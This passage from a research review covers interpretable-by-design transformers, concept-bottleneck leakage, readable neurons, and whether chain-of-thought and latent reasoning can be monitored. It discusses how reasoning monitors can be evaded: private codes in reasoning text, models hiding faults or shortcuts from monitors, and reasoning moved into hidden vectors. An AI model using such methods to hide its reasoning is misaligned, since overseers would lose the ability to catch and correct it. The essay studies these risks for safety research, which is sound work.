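When Zanarini and colleagues switched the memory off, the model's text became very repetitive, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.96 to 0.08. Giving every token in a passage the same average move also produced repetition, such as "benefits benefits benefits benefits". The model needs its memory, but an ordinary transformer would probably also fail without its multilayer perceptrons. Neither experiment tests whether a particular centroid means anything, and Zanarini and colleagues claim only that the structure is open to inspection. The "memory" also transforms each token separately, while attention still carries information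 between tokens in unlabelled vectors.

### Logical operations on unnamed features

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, changes what attention carries. An attention head copies a vector of values from the tokens it attends to. Oskin puts each value through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can stand for the degree to which some feature is present. Other units combine two of these degrees, a and b:

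- A and B: a × b
- A but not B: a × (1 − b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the results are 0.72 and 0.18. Extra training penalties push the values towards 0 or 1 and, in some versions, make each feature rare.

Oskin first tried tying each head's output to the vocabulary so that anyone could read off the words it favoured. But the heads learned to produce the same output whatever the text, roughly the overall frequency of each word. The final design restricts only what a head detects and lets it write anything to the residual stream.

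In five versions with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 per cent of the value channels became selective detectors, as did 70 to 95 per cent of those in the deepest layers. The models did about as well as a conventional transformer on standard language tests, though one version had worse perplexity on one test. Each result comes from a single training run.

Oskin's main example is the prompt "it was the best of times, it was the", which the model continues with "worst". The explanation combines a detector for superlatives with one for negation. An ordinary transformer gave the same answer, and a standard decoding tool found a superlative unit and a unit for negative words behind it. The main difference was in the attention heads, which the tool could not read in the ordinary model.

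A design that makes some parts of a model easier to interpret may obscure others. SoLU, an activation function from Anthropic, raised the share of neurons with an obvious interpretation from 35 to 60 per cent. According to the forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, it may also have made features that were already hard to interpret harder to find.

### Names before training and names after

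None of the three designs specifies what its parts stand for. Oskin fixes the operation "A and B" in advance, but a person labels A "superlative" only after seeing when it is active. For the Prototype Transformer, the language model GPT-5.1 proposed a theme for each prototype based on the ten passages that activated it most strongly. In Transformer Programs, someone also has to work out what a value such as 13 means.

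If researchers name a slot after training, they need the same evidence for that name as for a probe's label. The name may fit the ten passages that activate the slot most strongly but not the thousands that activate it more weakly. Dedicated slots are useful because researchers know where to look, but a neuron in an ordinary transformer also has a fixed location.

Concept bottleneck models first predict a list of concepts named in advance, such as whether the person in a photo is young, and then compute the answer from those predictions. Researchers have studied them mostly as image classifiers and have found that a predicted concept may not mean what its name says.

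### What 0.71 can hide

Suppose a model has to decide whether a photo shows a man or a woman, using only the probability that the person is young. For two photos of people of about the same age, it gives 0.70 for the woman and 0.71 for the man. A reader would treat these as the same value. But the next layer can compute

score for "man" = 1,000 × (p − 0.705)

This gives scores of −5 for the first photo and 5 for the second, which a sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.7 and 99.3 per cent. The concept "young" has therefore encoded the answer to a different question. A yes-or-no concept can hold one bit, while a probability with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can hold more than six bits.

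The numbers are invented, but *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" to help it predict "male". Such leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower the model's accuracy, and the concept can still be accurate.

Leakage can also make corrections harmful. If a person corrects "young" from 0.70 to 1, the score in the example jumps to 295 and the model classifies the woman as a man with certainty. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting a leaky model's concepts by hand can reduce its accuracy for this reason. It measures leakage as the model's accuracy above the highest level possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow at most 80 per cent and the model scores 86, the leakage is 6 points.

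Another method compares how much the predicted concepts and the true ones reveal about the answer. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, developed a measure of this kind and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. They tested it mainly on synthetic data. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two such measures for four designs, each from one training run:

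| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Basic concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |

ECBM scores almost perfectly on leakage only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score can therefore result from bypass, so a designer needs to test for both leakage and bypass.

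Concept-bottleneck language models also exist, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) cites one for designing proteins. No leakage figures appear to be available for any of them. I expect leakage to be a harder problem in language, because a short list of concepts can hardly determine the next word. The designer would need either a very long list or a side channel that lets information bypass the concepts. With a side channel, a model can legitimately exceed the accuracy limit set by the concepts, so the accuracy test no longer detects leakage.

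### Reading the neurons of ordinary models

These designs would have a clear advantage if ordinary language models were unreadable, as many researchers believed a few years ago. They thought models store more concepts than they have neurons by using the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Much of the field therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express each of a model's vectors as a combination of a few features from a large set.

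In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable as they are. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. He argues that many neurons that seem to mix meanings grew from one original meaning. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

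Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one counts weak activity and defines a single job. The computer scientist Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models.

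Firmer evidence comes from a later paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activity with values that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. A description that passes this test captures something about what the neuron does for the rest of the network.

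A neuron can add the same thing in response to inputs that look unrelated, so it can matter whether one describes what activates the neuron or what it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron that adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

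This result depends on another decoder, the J-lens, which translates a model's intermediate vectors into words using an average over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version.

Neurons can also be used to steer models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that this worked about as well as steering with trained methods, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders can, without requiring a second network.

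Even when its individual neurons are readable, a model is still hard to read because there are so many of them. Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in their model's expert layers with only a 2.9 per cent rise in its prediction loss. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. As models in the Gemma 3 family grow, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, which would take a person more than three days to read at one neuron per second.

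### Turning activations into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector from the original model into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

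Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the method's descriptions helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. The descriptions also revealed cases in which the model represented a conversation as a test, although this didn't appear in its output.

But training rewards the system for rebuilding the vector, whether or not its description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started training with entirely implausible descriptions. The resulting system rebuilt vectors nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The two copies can evidently use sentences as a code, much as the model in the earlier example used 0.71. Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts some of these systems, warns that they can give incorrect explanations.

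In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

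| Test | The three designs | Ordinary models with decoded neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Partly: the parts or operations are fixed in advance, but their meanings need decoding | Fail: every meaning needs decoding, though the descriptions are increasingly accurate |
| Complete | Fail: the residual stream still carries unlabelled vectors | Fail, for the same reason |
| Used | Partly: disabling a prototype makes related words less likely, by widely varying amounts | Partly: neurons can steer behaviour, and descriptions predict much of their effect |
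| Checkable | Fail: the evidence comes from samples of text | Fail, for the same reason |

### One direct comparison

Only Yordanov and colleagues appear to have compared built-in parts with decoded ones in models trained on the same data. They had GPT-5.1 rate the prototypes, the attention heads of the matching transformer, and features from a sparse autoencoder trained on that transformer. GPT-5.1 was given the passages that activated each of these most strongly, and it rated how clearly one theme stood out, how many passages fitted that theme, and how many unrelated themes there were.

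| Part | Clarity of main theme (1–10) | Coverage (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest variance | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| Most frequent autoencoder features | 5.52 | 7.47 | 4.68 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Null baseline | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

The prototypes score better, but the difference is much smaller than the variation within each group, which is about 2 points for clarity. Even the prototypes average nearly four themes each. The comparison also leaves out the ordinary transformer's neurons, which may now be the strongest alternative. The Prototype Transformer has ordinary multilayer perceptrons too, so explaining its output would also require decoding their neurons.

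Finding tidy themes also falls short of understanding what a model does. No published test seems to have given people or AI agents the same task on a model with dedicated slots and an equally capable ordinary model, with the best current tools for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a suitable task, in which agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers could train the same hidden fault into both kinds of model and measure how often, and how quickly, investigators find it.

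## Chain of thought as written state

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes as text before it answers. It is the most widely used form of explicit state, and unlike the language models in the last section, a model needs no new parts to produce it. Anyone can read it without a probe, and developers already run automated monitors that scan it for signs of misbehaviour.

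### How a written token adds steps

Take an invented transformer with three layers, each of which can add two numbers. It has to add 4, 7, 5, 9 and 6 in order. That takes four additions, so without writing anything it runs out of layers at 25. If it writes each total as it goes, every token needs only one addition:

| Total written | Read from the text so far | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | none |
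| 11 | 4 and 7 | 4 + 7 |
| 16 | 11 and 5 | 11 + 5 |
| 25 | 16 and 9 | 16 + 9 |
| 31 | 25 and 6 | 25 + 6 |

When the model computes 25, the result is in its top layer, and the model can only get it back to the lower layers by writing it as a token. On the next pass, 25 enters the bottom layer as ordinary input, and the model can use all three layers again. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore take up to about L × T sequential steps instead of L.

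A real transformer could add five numbers in pairs, as it can with parity, so written steps matter more for tasks such as tracking five objects over long sequences.

Writing also discretises the state. The top layer scores every token in the vocabulary, but the model feeds only the chosen token back in, so a slightly imprecise representation of 25 becomes exactly 25. This reduces capacity, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries fewer than 17 bits, while the hidden vector it came from has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

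### Neurons for sixty states

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests this on three tasks, each with 60 states. The easiest is addition modulo 60, and the hardest uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A small GPT-2-style transformer receives a list of moves, then writes the state after each one. It is trained on the correct state after every move, so this is trace supervision in the form of text.

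With written states, the transformer learned all three tasks almost perfectly at every length it was trained on. Ordinary transformers and state-space models failed on the longer sequences of five-object moves. When trained on moves of one type and tested on moves of every type, the transformer with written states made no mistakes, whereas an LSTM did. This suggests that the transformer was working from the states it had written and not from patterns in the list of moves.

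Activation patching located the computation mainly in the multilayer perceptrons. At each step, the model has to combine the previous state with the next move, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 possible combinations, 60 for each resulting state. Zhang and colleagues recorded which combinations activated each neuron and could assign 90.0 per cent of the neurons in the last layer, and 79.6 per cent in the layer before, to a particular resulting state. About 15 per cent of the last layer's neurons matched the 60 combinations for their state perfectly.

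They then measured the overlap between the sets of active neurons for pairs of inputs, dividing the number of neurons active for both by the number active for either. If one input activates neurons 1 to 4 and another activates neurons 2 to 5, the overlap is 3/5. The overlap was close to 1 for inputs that lead to the same state and close to 0 for inputs that lead to different states. So each written state corresponded to its own, nearly separate set of neurons, a much clearer internal representation than any researchers found in transformers that track permutations without writing out intermediate states.

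The model still did not generalise to longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 moves, it got 99 per cent of 20-move sequences completely right, 53 per cent of 23-move sequences, and none of the 30-move sequences. An LSTM got them all right. Learning all 3,600 transitions is not enough for a transformer, because it also has to find the next move in the list, and it may fail to do that when the list is longer.

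### Collisions with and without written reasoning

*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (Rawat, Flek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 7-billion-parameter language models. It compares the transformer Olmo 3 with a hybrid that replaces some of the attention with recurrent layers but has the same training data and schedule. Each model had one version that answered immediately, with at most 40 tokens, and another that reasoned first, with at most 6,000.

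In one task, particles of equal mass collide in pairs and exchange velocities, so finding their final velocities amounts to tracking a permutation. If A, B and C start with velocities 2, 5 and 7, and A hits B before B hits C, then A ends with 5, B with 7 and C with 2. The model picks a particle's final velocity from four options.

Without written reasoning, the transformer and the hybrid did equally badly. They scored between 27 and 40 per cent whether there were 4 particles and 4 collisions or 64 of each, and guessing gives 25. With written reasoning, both were nearly perfect on short problems, but the hybrid did better on longer ones. At 32 particles and 32 collisions, the transformer scored 49 per cent and the hybrid 93. At 64 of each, they scored 3 and 45 per cent, counting missing or unreadable answers as wrong.

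About 97 per cent of the hybrid's readable answers to the longest problems were correct, so most of its failures were runs that produced no readable answer. The 6,000-token limit may explain some of these. On a second task, which combines swaps with looking up a planet in a table, written reasoning again helped both designs, but the hybrid's advantage was less clear.

Rawat and colleagues call their results suggestive because they tested one family of models on two tasks. The names of the released models also suggest that the two reasoning versions differed in their final training. Still, both could write down anything, and one kept track for much longer. A model's use of its written state evidently depends on the hidden computation that reads it.

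### A state that need not be an explanation

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, ask us to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results, but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and you might use abbreviations only you understand. Someone who walked in later could easily misread the board, even though you depended on it completely.

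Their formal version is a short update rule, in which Sₖ is all the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding a token at the end:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is a sum of products of earlier ones, so a program can compute the next number from the list even if it has no other memory. The list is the program's state, but few people would accept "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" as an explanation of 42, because it does not contain the rule.

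Two variations show that a written state can fail to explain a computation. The first program computes two numbers at a time but writes only the second. It leaves an incomplete record, 1, 5, 42, and recomputes the missing numbers whenever it needs them. The second program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. It leaves 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and works just as well, but its symbols do not mean what a reader would think. Levy and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise serve some purpose other than its plain meaning.

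The example of the added 10 shows only that a private code is possible. Zhang's model has no such code for its states, because its training specified what each written state had to be. Reasoning models usually learn from whether the final answer was right, which constrains the meaning of their text much less.

The text is also not strictly the only thing that persists. When a transformer writes a new token, attention can read the hidden vectors at all the earlier tokens. Levy and colleagues correctly reply that the model could recompute everything in these vectors from the tokens. But a human reader cannot, and the vectors can contain results that the model never wrote down. Because these results can only move upwards through the layers, the model can build on them for only a limited number of steps without writing anything down.

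Zhang and colleagues trained a model on records with some states left out. Before the model wrote the next state, a probe could already decode that state and the two after it from the hidden vector, with later states appearing in higher layers. The model had learned to take up to three steps at once, so it could still have computed a state that was missing from its text.

### False, empty and idle text

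One way to test whether a model uses its written text is to change that text. Zhang and colleagues inserted false states into their model's record. The next prediction was still almost always right unless the last state was false, in which case accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent, about what guessing among 60 states would give. So the model used only the latest written state.

They then trained the model on records in which the last state was sometimes false, and its accuracy in such cases rose to 89.6 per cent. Probes showed that the hidden vector still carried the true previous state up to the last layer, so the model had probably recovered it from the vectors at earlier positions. This bypass of the written state makes the model more reliable but its text less informative, because editing the last state to see what follows would now usually make no difference.

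Another test had the model produce identical pause tokens instead of states. These give it extra vectors to compute with but pass no information from the top layer back to the bottom. The pause model handled somewhat longer sequences than an ordinary transformer before it also failed, so the content of the tokens mattered on this task, not just their number.

By contrast, Levy and colleagues cite studies in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning still answered accurately. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if the tasks were short enough to solve without written reasoning, or if the models had learned to use the irrelevant words as a code. Levy and colleagues also cite a large body of work on faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects what produced the answer. Models often leave out factors that influenced them, and sometimes disregard details of what they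 have just written.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning affects its answer. They cut each chain of thought off at successive points, let the model continue from each point, and estimated how likely it was to reach its original answer. A passage counted as consequential if adding it changed that probability by more than 0.10, with at least 95 per cent confidence. At least one such passage appeared in 41.9 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's chains on difficult science questions, but in only 15 per cent of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's chains on everyday moral disputes.

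In most cases, a reader could not have pointed to a passage that decided the answer. Chains without such a passage may still have value, because many small shifts could add up. Some questions may also have been settled before the reasoning began.

| Test | Small models that write every state | Reasoning text of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | Pass: each token names one state | Mostly: the words are readable, but the model may use them differently |
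| Complete | Fail: hidden vectors can hold states before the model writes them | Fail: the text leaves out influences, and attention can reach unwritten results |
| Used | Pass for the latest state, unless training has taught the model to distrust it | Mixed: many chains have no passage that clearly shifts the answer |
| Checkable | Fail: accuracy reaches zero at 30 moves | Fail: there is no declared rule to check |

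### Useful without being complete

A monitor can notice that something is wrong with a computation without having a full account of it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for oversight on this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They accept that the chain of thought is incomplete, and compare it to the activations in a single layer, which also capture only part of the process. When models have exploited a flaw in a test or followed a malicious instruction on a web page, they have often written this in their reasoning, which has allowed monitors to catch them.

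They give two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. The first is necessity, since a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, as in the running sum. If a harmful plan takes that much thought, at least part of it must be written down. The second is propensity, meaning that a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, because it learned to reason that way.

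Necessity is the stronger reason, and it partly answers Levy's argument. A model that can add only three numbers silently has to write a total at least every few steps, however it phrases the rest. But it could still write that total in a code that people can't read. On this point, Korbak and colleagues rely on pretraining, which gives current models a strong tendency to use words as people do, though they warn that heavy training on final answers could weaken it.

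The reasoning a model has to write out may look harmless while the incriminating part stays in its activations, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. A harmless-looking chain of thought on an easy task is therefore weak evidence of safety.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors that could read a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the bad cases and leaves alone 90 per cent of the good ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

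Unlike the test of use, this score measures whether a reader can use the text to predict what a model will do. The text can be a good predictor even if the model would have done the same without it.

### Two measures of what may be lost

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which tracks how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can shape its reasoning text on request, called controllability, as the model is developed. These measures correspond roughly to Korbak's two grounds. A model that can do more reasoning silently has less need to write it down, and a model that can control its reasoning text could depart from its usual habits.

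OpenAI had described a test of controllability earlier in the year, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test pairs questions from existing benchmarks with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters, and measures how often the model complies. Thirteen models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

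The November findings are less reassuring, because models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing. Since pretraining lowers perplexity, ordinary progress reduces the need for visible reasoning. In the running-sum example, the model can add more and more numbers before it has to write a total. A forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates with better reasoning without writing.

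Some architectural changes have the same effect. It is strongest in latent reasoning models such as Coconut and CODI, because they replace text with vectors. Researchers are also debating whether OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase controllability, and so can training on text from other models. In the earlier study, reinforcement learning reduced it, and one small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during this training. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and the training, and the low scores of early 2026 were not a permanent feature of reasoning models.

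Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently will not necessarily do so, and this ability is not evidence about problems beyond it. Controllability is imperfect for a similar reason. A model that can write in lowercase when asked may lack the inclination and skill to hide a plan, while one that fails this formatting test may still leave out important reasoning. OpenAI notes that its test might overestimate or underestimate the relevant ability. Even so, Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

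In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute draw on tests of new models before release. They report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Training text to predict the answer

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. One method is to reward a model when a monitor reads its reasoning correctly, but the model can learn to satisfy the monitor without making its reasoning more informative. According to a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), training directly on the reasoning text made one model mention its shortcuts less often even as it took more of them.

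Anwar and colleagues avoid using a monitor. For each question x, they sample several pairs of a reasoning text z and an output o. They then measure how much more likely each output is after its own reasoning than after the average reasoning for that question:

reward = (log p(o | x, z) − log of the average of p(o | x, z′)) / length of o

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 after three other samples of reasoning. The average of the four is 0.4, so the reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If the answer were equally likely after every sample, the reward would be 0, because reading the reasoning would not help predict the answer. Training concentrates on the least informative samples.

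A model could earn this reward with a private code as easily as with plain English. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the model changes which outputs follow a given text, which discourages it from giving old words new meanings. The penalty cannot remove a code that the model already has, because it ties each text to the meaning that text had at the start.

In one experiment, researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. Another model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was from 0 to 4, and the combined score for science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss.

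They also started from models that had learned to hide faults in their work. A monitor had caught almost none of the bad solutions that one such model wrote in a programming task. After the new training, the monitor caught more than a third of the remaining bad solutions, with few false alarms, and the share of correct programs rose from 11 to 49 per cent. When the researchers swapped reasoning texts between the old model and the new one, the text accounted for most of the improvement. The old model could write correct programs when it continued from better reasoning, which is good evidence that it used the text.

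The effect on consequential passages is much less certain. The share of shortened chains with at least one such passage rose from 37.4 to 41.9 per cent, but the 95 per cent intervals are about 13 points wide and overlap for most of their length. In the experiments that repaired damaged reasoning, the researchers had caused the damage deliberately, so it is still unclear whether the method would repair faults that arise in ordinary training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) instead trains models on specific monitoring tasks. It reports general improvements with three methods, though its two scores sometimes give conflicting results for the same task.

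One of Anwar's experiments compares written state with hidden state directly. A reasoning model with 7 billion parameters worked on requests that might lead to harmful answers. At various points in its reasoning, two other language models read the text and predicted whether the answer would be safe, and a linear probe made the same prediction from the hidden vector at the last token. These are their accuracies before and after the new training, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, so that guessing gives 50 per cent:

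| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | Qwen3.5-35B, reading the text | Probe on the hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Making the text more informative helped both the probe and the readers, but the probe did better on every benchmark before and after the change. Although the probe had the advantage of training on labelled examples, it can detect only what it was trained to detect, while a reader of the text can notice a problem that nobody labelled.

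## Latent reasoning models, which remove the written state

Writing out a chain of thought is slow because the model has to run again for every token. A latent reasoning model saves time by feeding hidden vectors back into itself as intermediate steps. Researchers usually train such a model on written reasoning and then make it do without the text. This removes the kind of readable state that other designs add to a network, so researchers can check how much of it a reader could still recover.

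### Feeding a vector back

A model that writes its reasoning feeds each chosen token back into its bottom layer. Coconut and CODI, two widely studied latent reasoning models, feed back the top layer's vector instead. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, write the step as

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the top layer's vector at step t, and eₜ₊₁ is the next input. In Coconut, g leaves the vector unchanged, while CODI uses a small trained network for g. A marker starts the latent steps, and a second marker ends them after a fixed number of steps, usually six. The model then writes its answer as text.

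When a latent reasoning model computes the running sum 4 + 7 + 5 + 9 + 6, it passes its whole vector for the fourth total to the next step instead of the token 25. The vector may represent 25, both 25 and 26 at once, or something that has no name. It can carry more information than a token, but the model no longer rounds its state to a single token at each step, and readers have no token to inspect.

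Coconut starts as a model that writes its steps, and each stage of training replaces one more written step with a latent one. For the sum, the model might write 11, 16 and 25 before answering 31. After one stage, it would produce a vector and then write 16 and 25 before answering. After three, it would produce three vectors and then answer 31.

CODI trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out the reasoning and the answer, while the student takes latent steps and writes only the answer. Training penalises any difference between their hidden vectors at a token just before the answer, and the penalty adjusts only the student. Neither method specifies what a particular latent vector should contain.

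Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained both kinds on school arithmetic problems and on ProsQA, a logic dataset. A ProsQA question lists facts such as "every cat is a mammal" and asks which category something belongs to. These are the accuracies:

| Task and base model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
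| Arithmetic, GPT-2 | 16.8% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.2% |
| Arithmetic, Llama 1B | 30.1% | 59.4% | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 74.2% | 98.0% | 81.6% |
| ProsQA, Llama 1B | 87.8% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

On arithmetic problems, CODI roughly matched written reasoning on GPT-2 while using 12 tokens per problem instead of 31. The ProsQA results look even better. Earlier researchers thought this was because a latent vector could hold several candidate paths at once, which let Coconut explore the facts by breadth-first search instead of committing to one path as written text must.

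### Steps that the models can do without

To test this explanation, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early by inserting the end marker after zero to five steps, then compared the model's answer with the one it gave after all six. On ProsQA and a similar dataset called ProntoQA, the models rarely needed any latent steps to reach the same answer. Models with written reasoning needed 47 to 98 per cent of their text.

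The latent models had learned from written solutions, which the immediate-answer models never saw. To give every mode the same training, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained new models that could answer in all three ways. On the logic tasks, Coconut then had no advantage over answering immediately, and CODI's scores were within 0.4 percentage points of the immediate-answer scores. This shows that the latent models' earlier advantage on these tasks came from their training data.

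In arithmetic, by contrast, the early-stopping test showed that every model needed at least some of its steps, so arithmetic is the only case in which it makes sense to ask what the steps contain.

### Reading 30, 40 and 70

In one of the arithmetic problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

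Dilgren and Wiegreffe passed each of Coconut's latent vectors through the model's own output stage, as if the model were about to write a token, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. This method needs no trained probe. Here are some of the tokens from the GPT-2 version, which answered correctly:

| Vector | Tokens near the top | Matching part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a marker, 3, 10 | The numbers for the first product |
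| 2 | 30, −20, 20 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| 3 | an end marker, "whereas" | None |
| 4 | a marker, 5, 8 | The numbers for the second product |
| 5 | 40, 7.0, 44 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| 6 | a marker, 30 | The first product again |
| 7 | 70, 74 | 30 + 40 = 70 |

The match is striking, but a person who did not know the solution would have to pick these numbers out from others such as −20 and 44. The vectors also rarely encode operators, so a reader cannot tell from the list whether 3 and 10 should be multiplied or added, whereas written reasoning would have included both the relevant numbers and the operation.

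To see how common such matches are, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. It looks for each step's inputs in earlier vectors and counts a solution as found only if every step is there. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it found the standard solution for 54 per cent of correctly answered problems, or 65 per cent if other valid solutions also counted. The figure rose to 93 per cent when the program could also take a step's inputs from the question itself.

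For the other three models, the figure was between 65 and 71 per cent, but it fell to between 8 and 17 per cent without the numbers in the question. Their vectors mostly hold results, such as 30 and 40, and leave out the numbers that produced them. The 65 to 93 per cent range therefore measures how often the intermediate results can be found.

Ten tokens per vector leave some room for chance matches, so the researchers also searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions appeared in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases. When a model answered incorrectly, a correct solution was still present in 24 to 36 per cent of cases, usually alongside a wrong one that scored higher.

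A second method needs no known solution. It starts with a calculation that might have produced the top number in a vector, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the number changes to match. If Carmen had solved 6 crosswords, for example, the second vector should show 60. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method produced a full solution in 93 per cent of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass one of three checks, and in 67 per cent when each step had to pass all three. The Llama version did much worse, with a drop of up to 49 percentage points.

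The method also succeeded less often when the answer was wrong, by up to 62 points. A monitor could treat a missing solution as a warning that the answer is more likely to be wrong. But readers have the most reason to want an explanation when the answer is wrong, and the method fails most often in those cases.

### The same patterns without feedback

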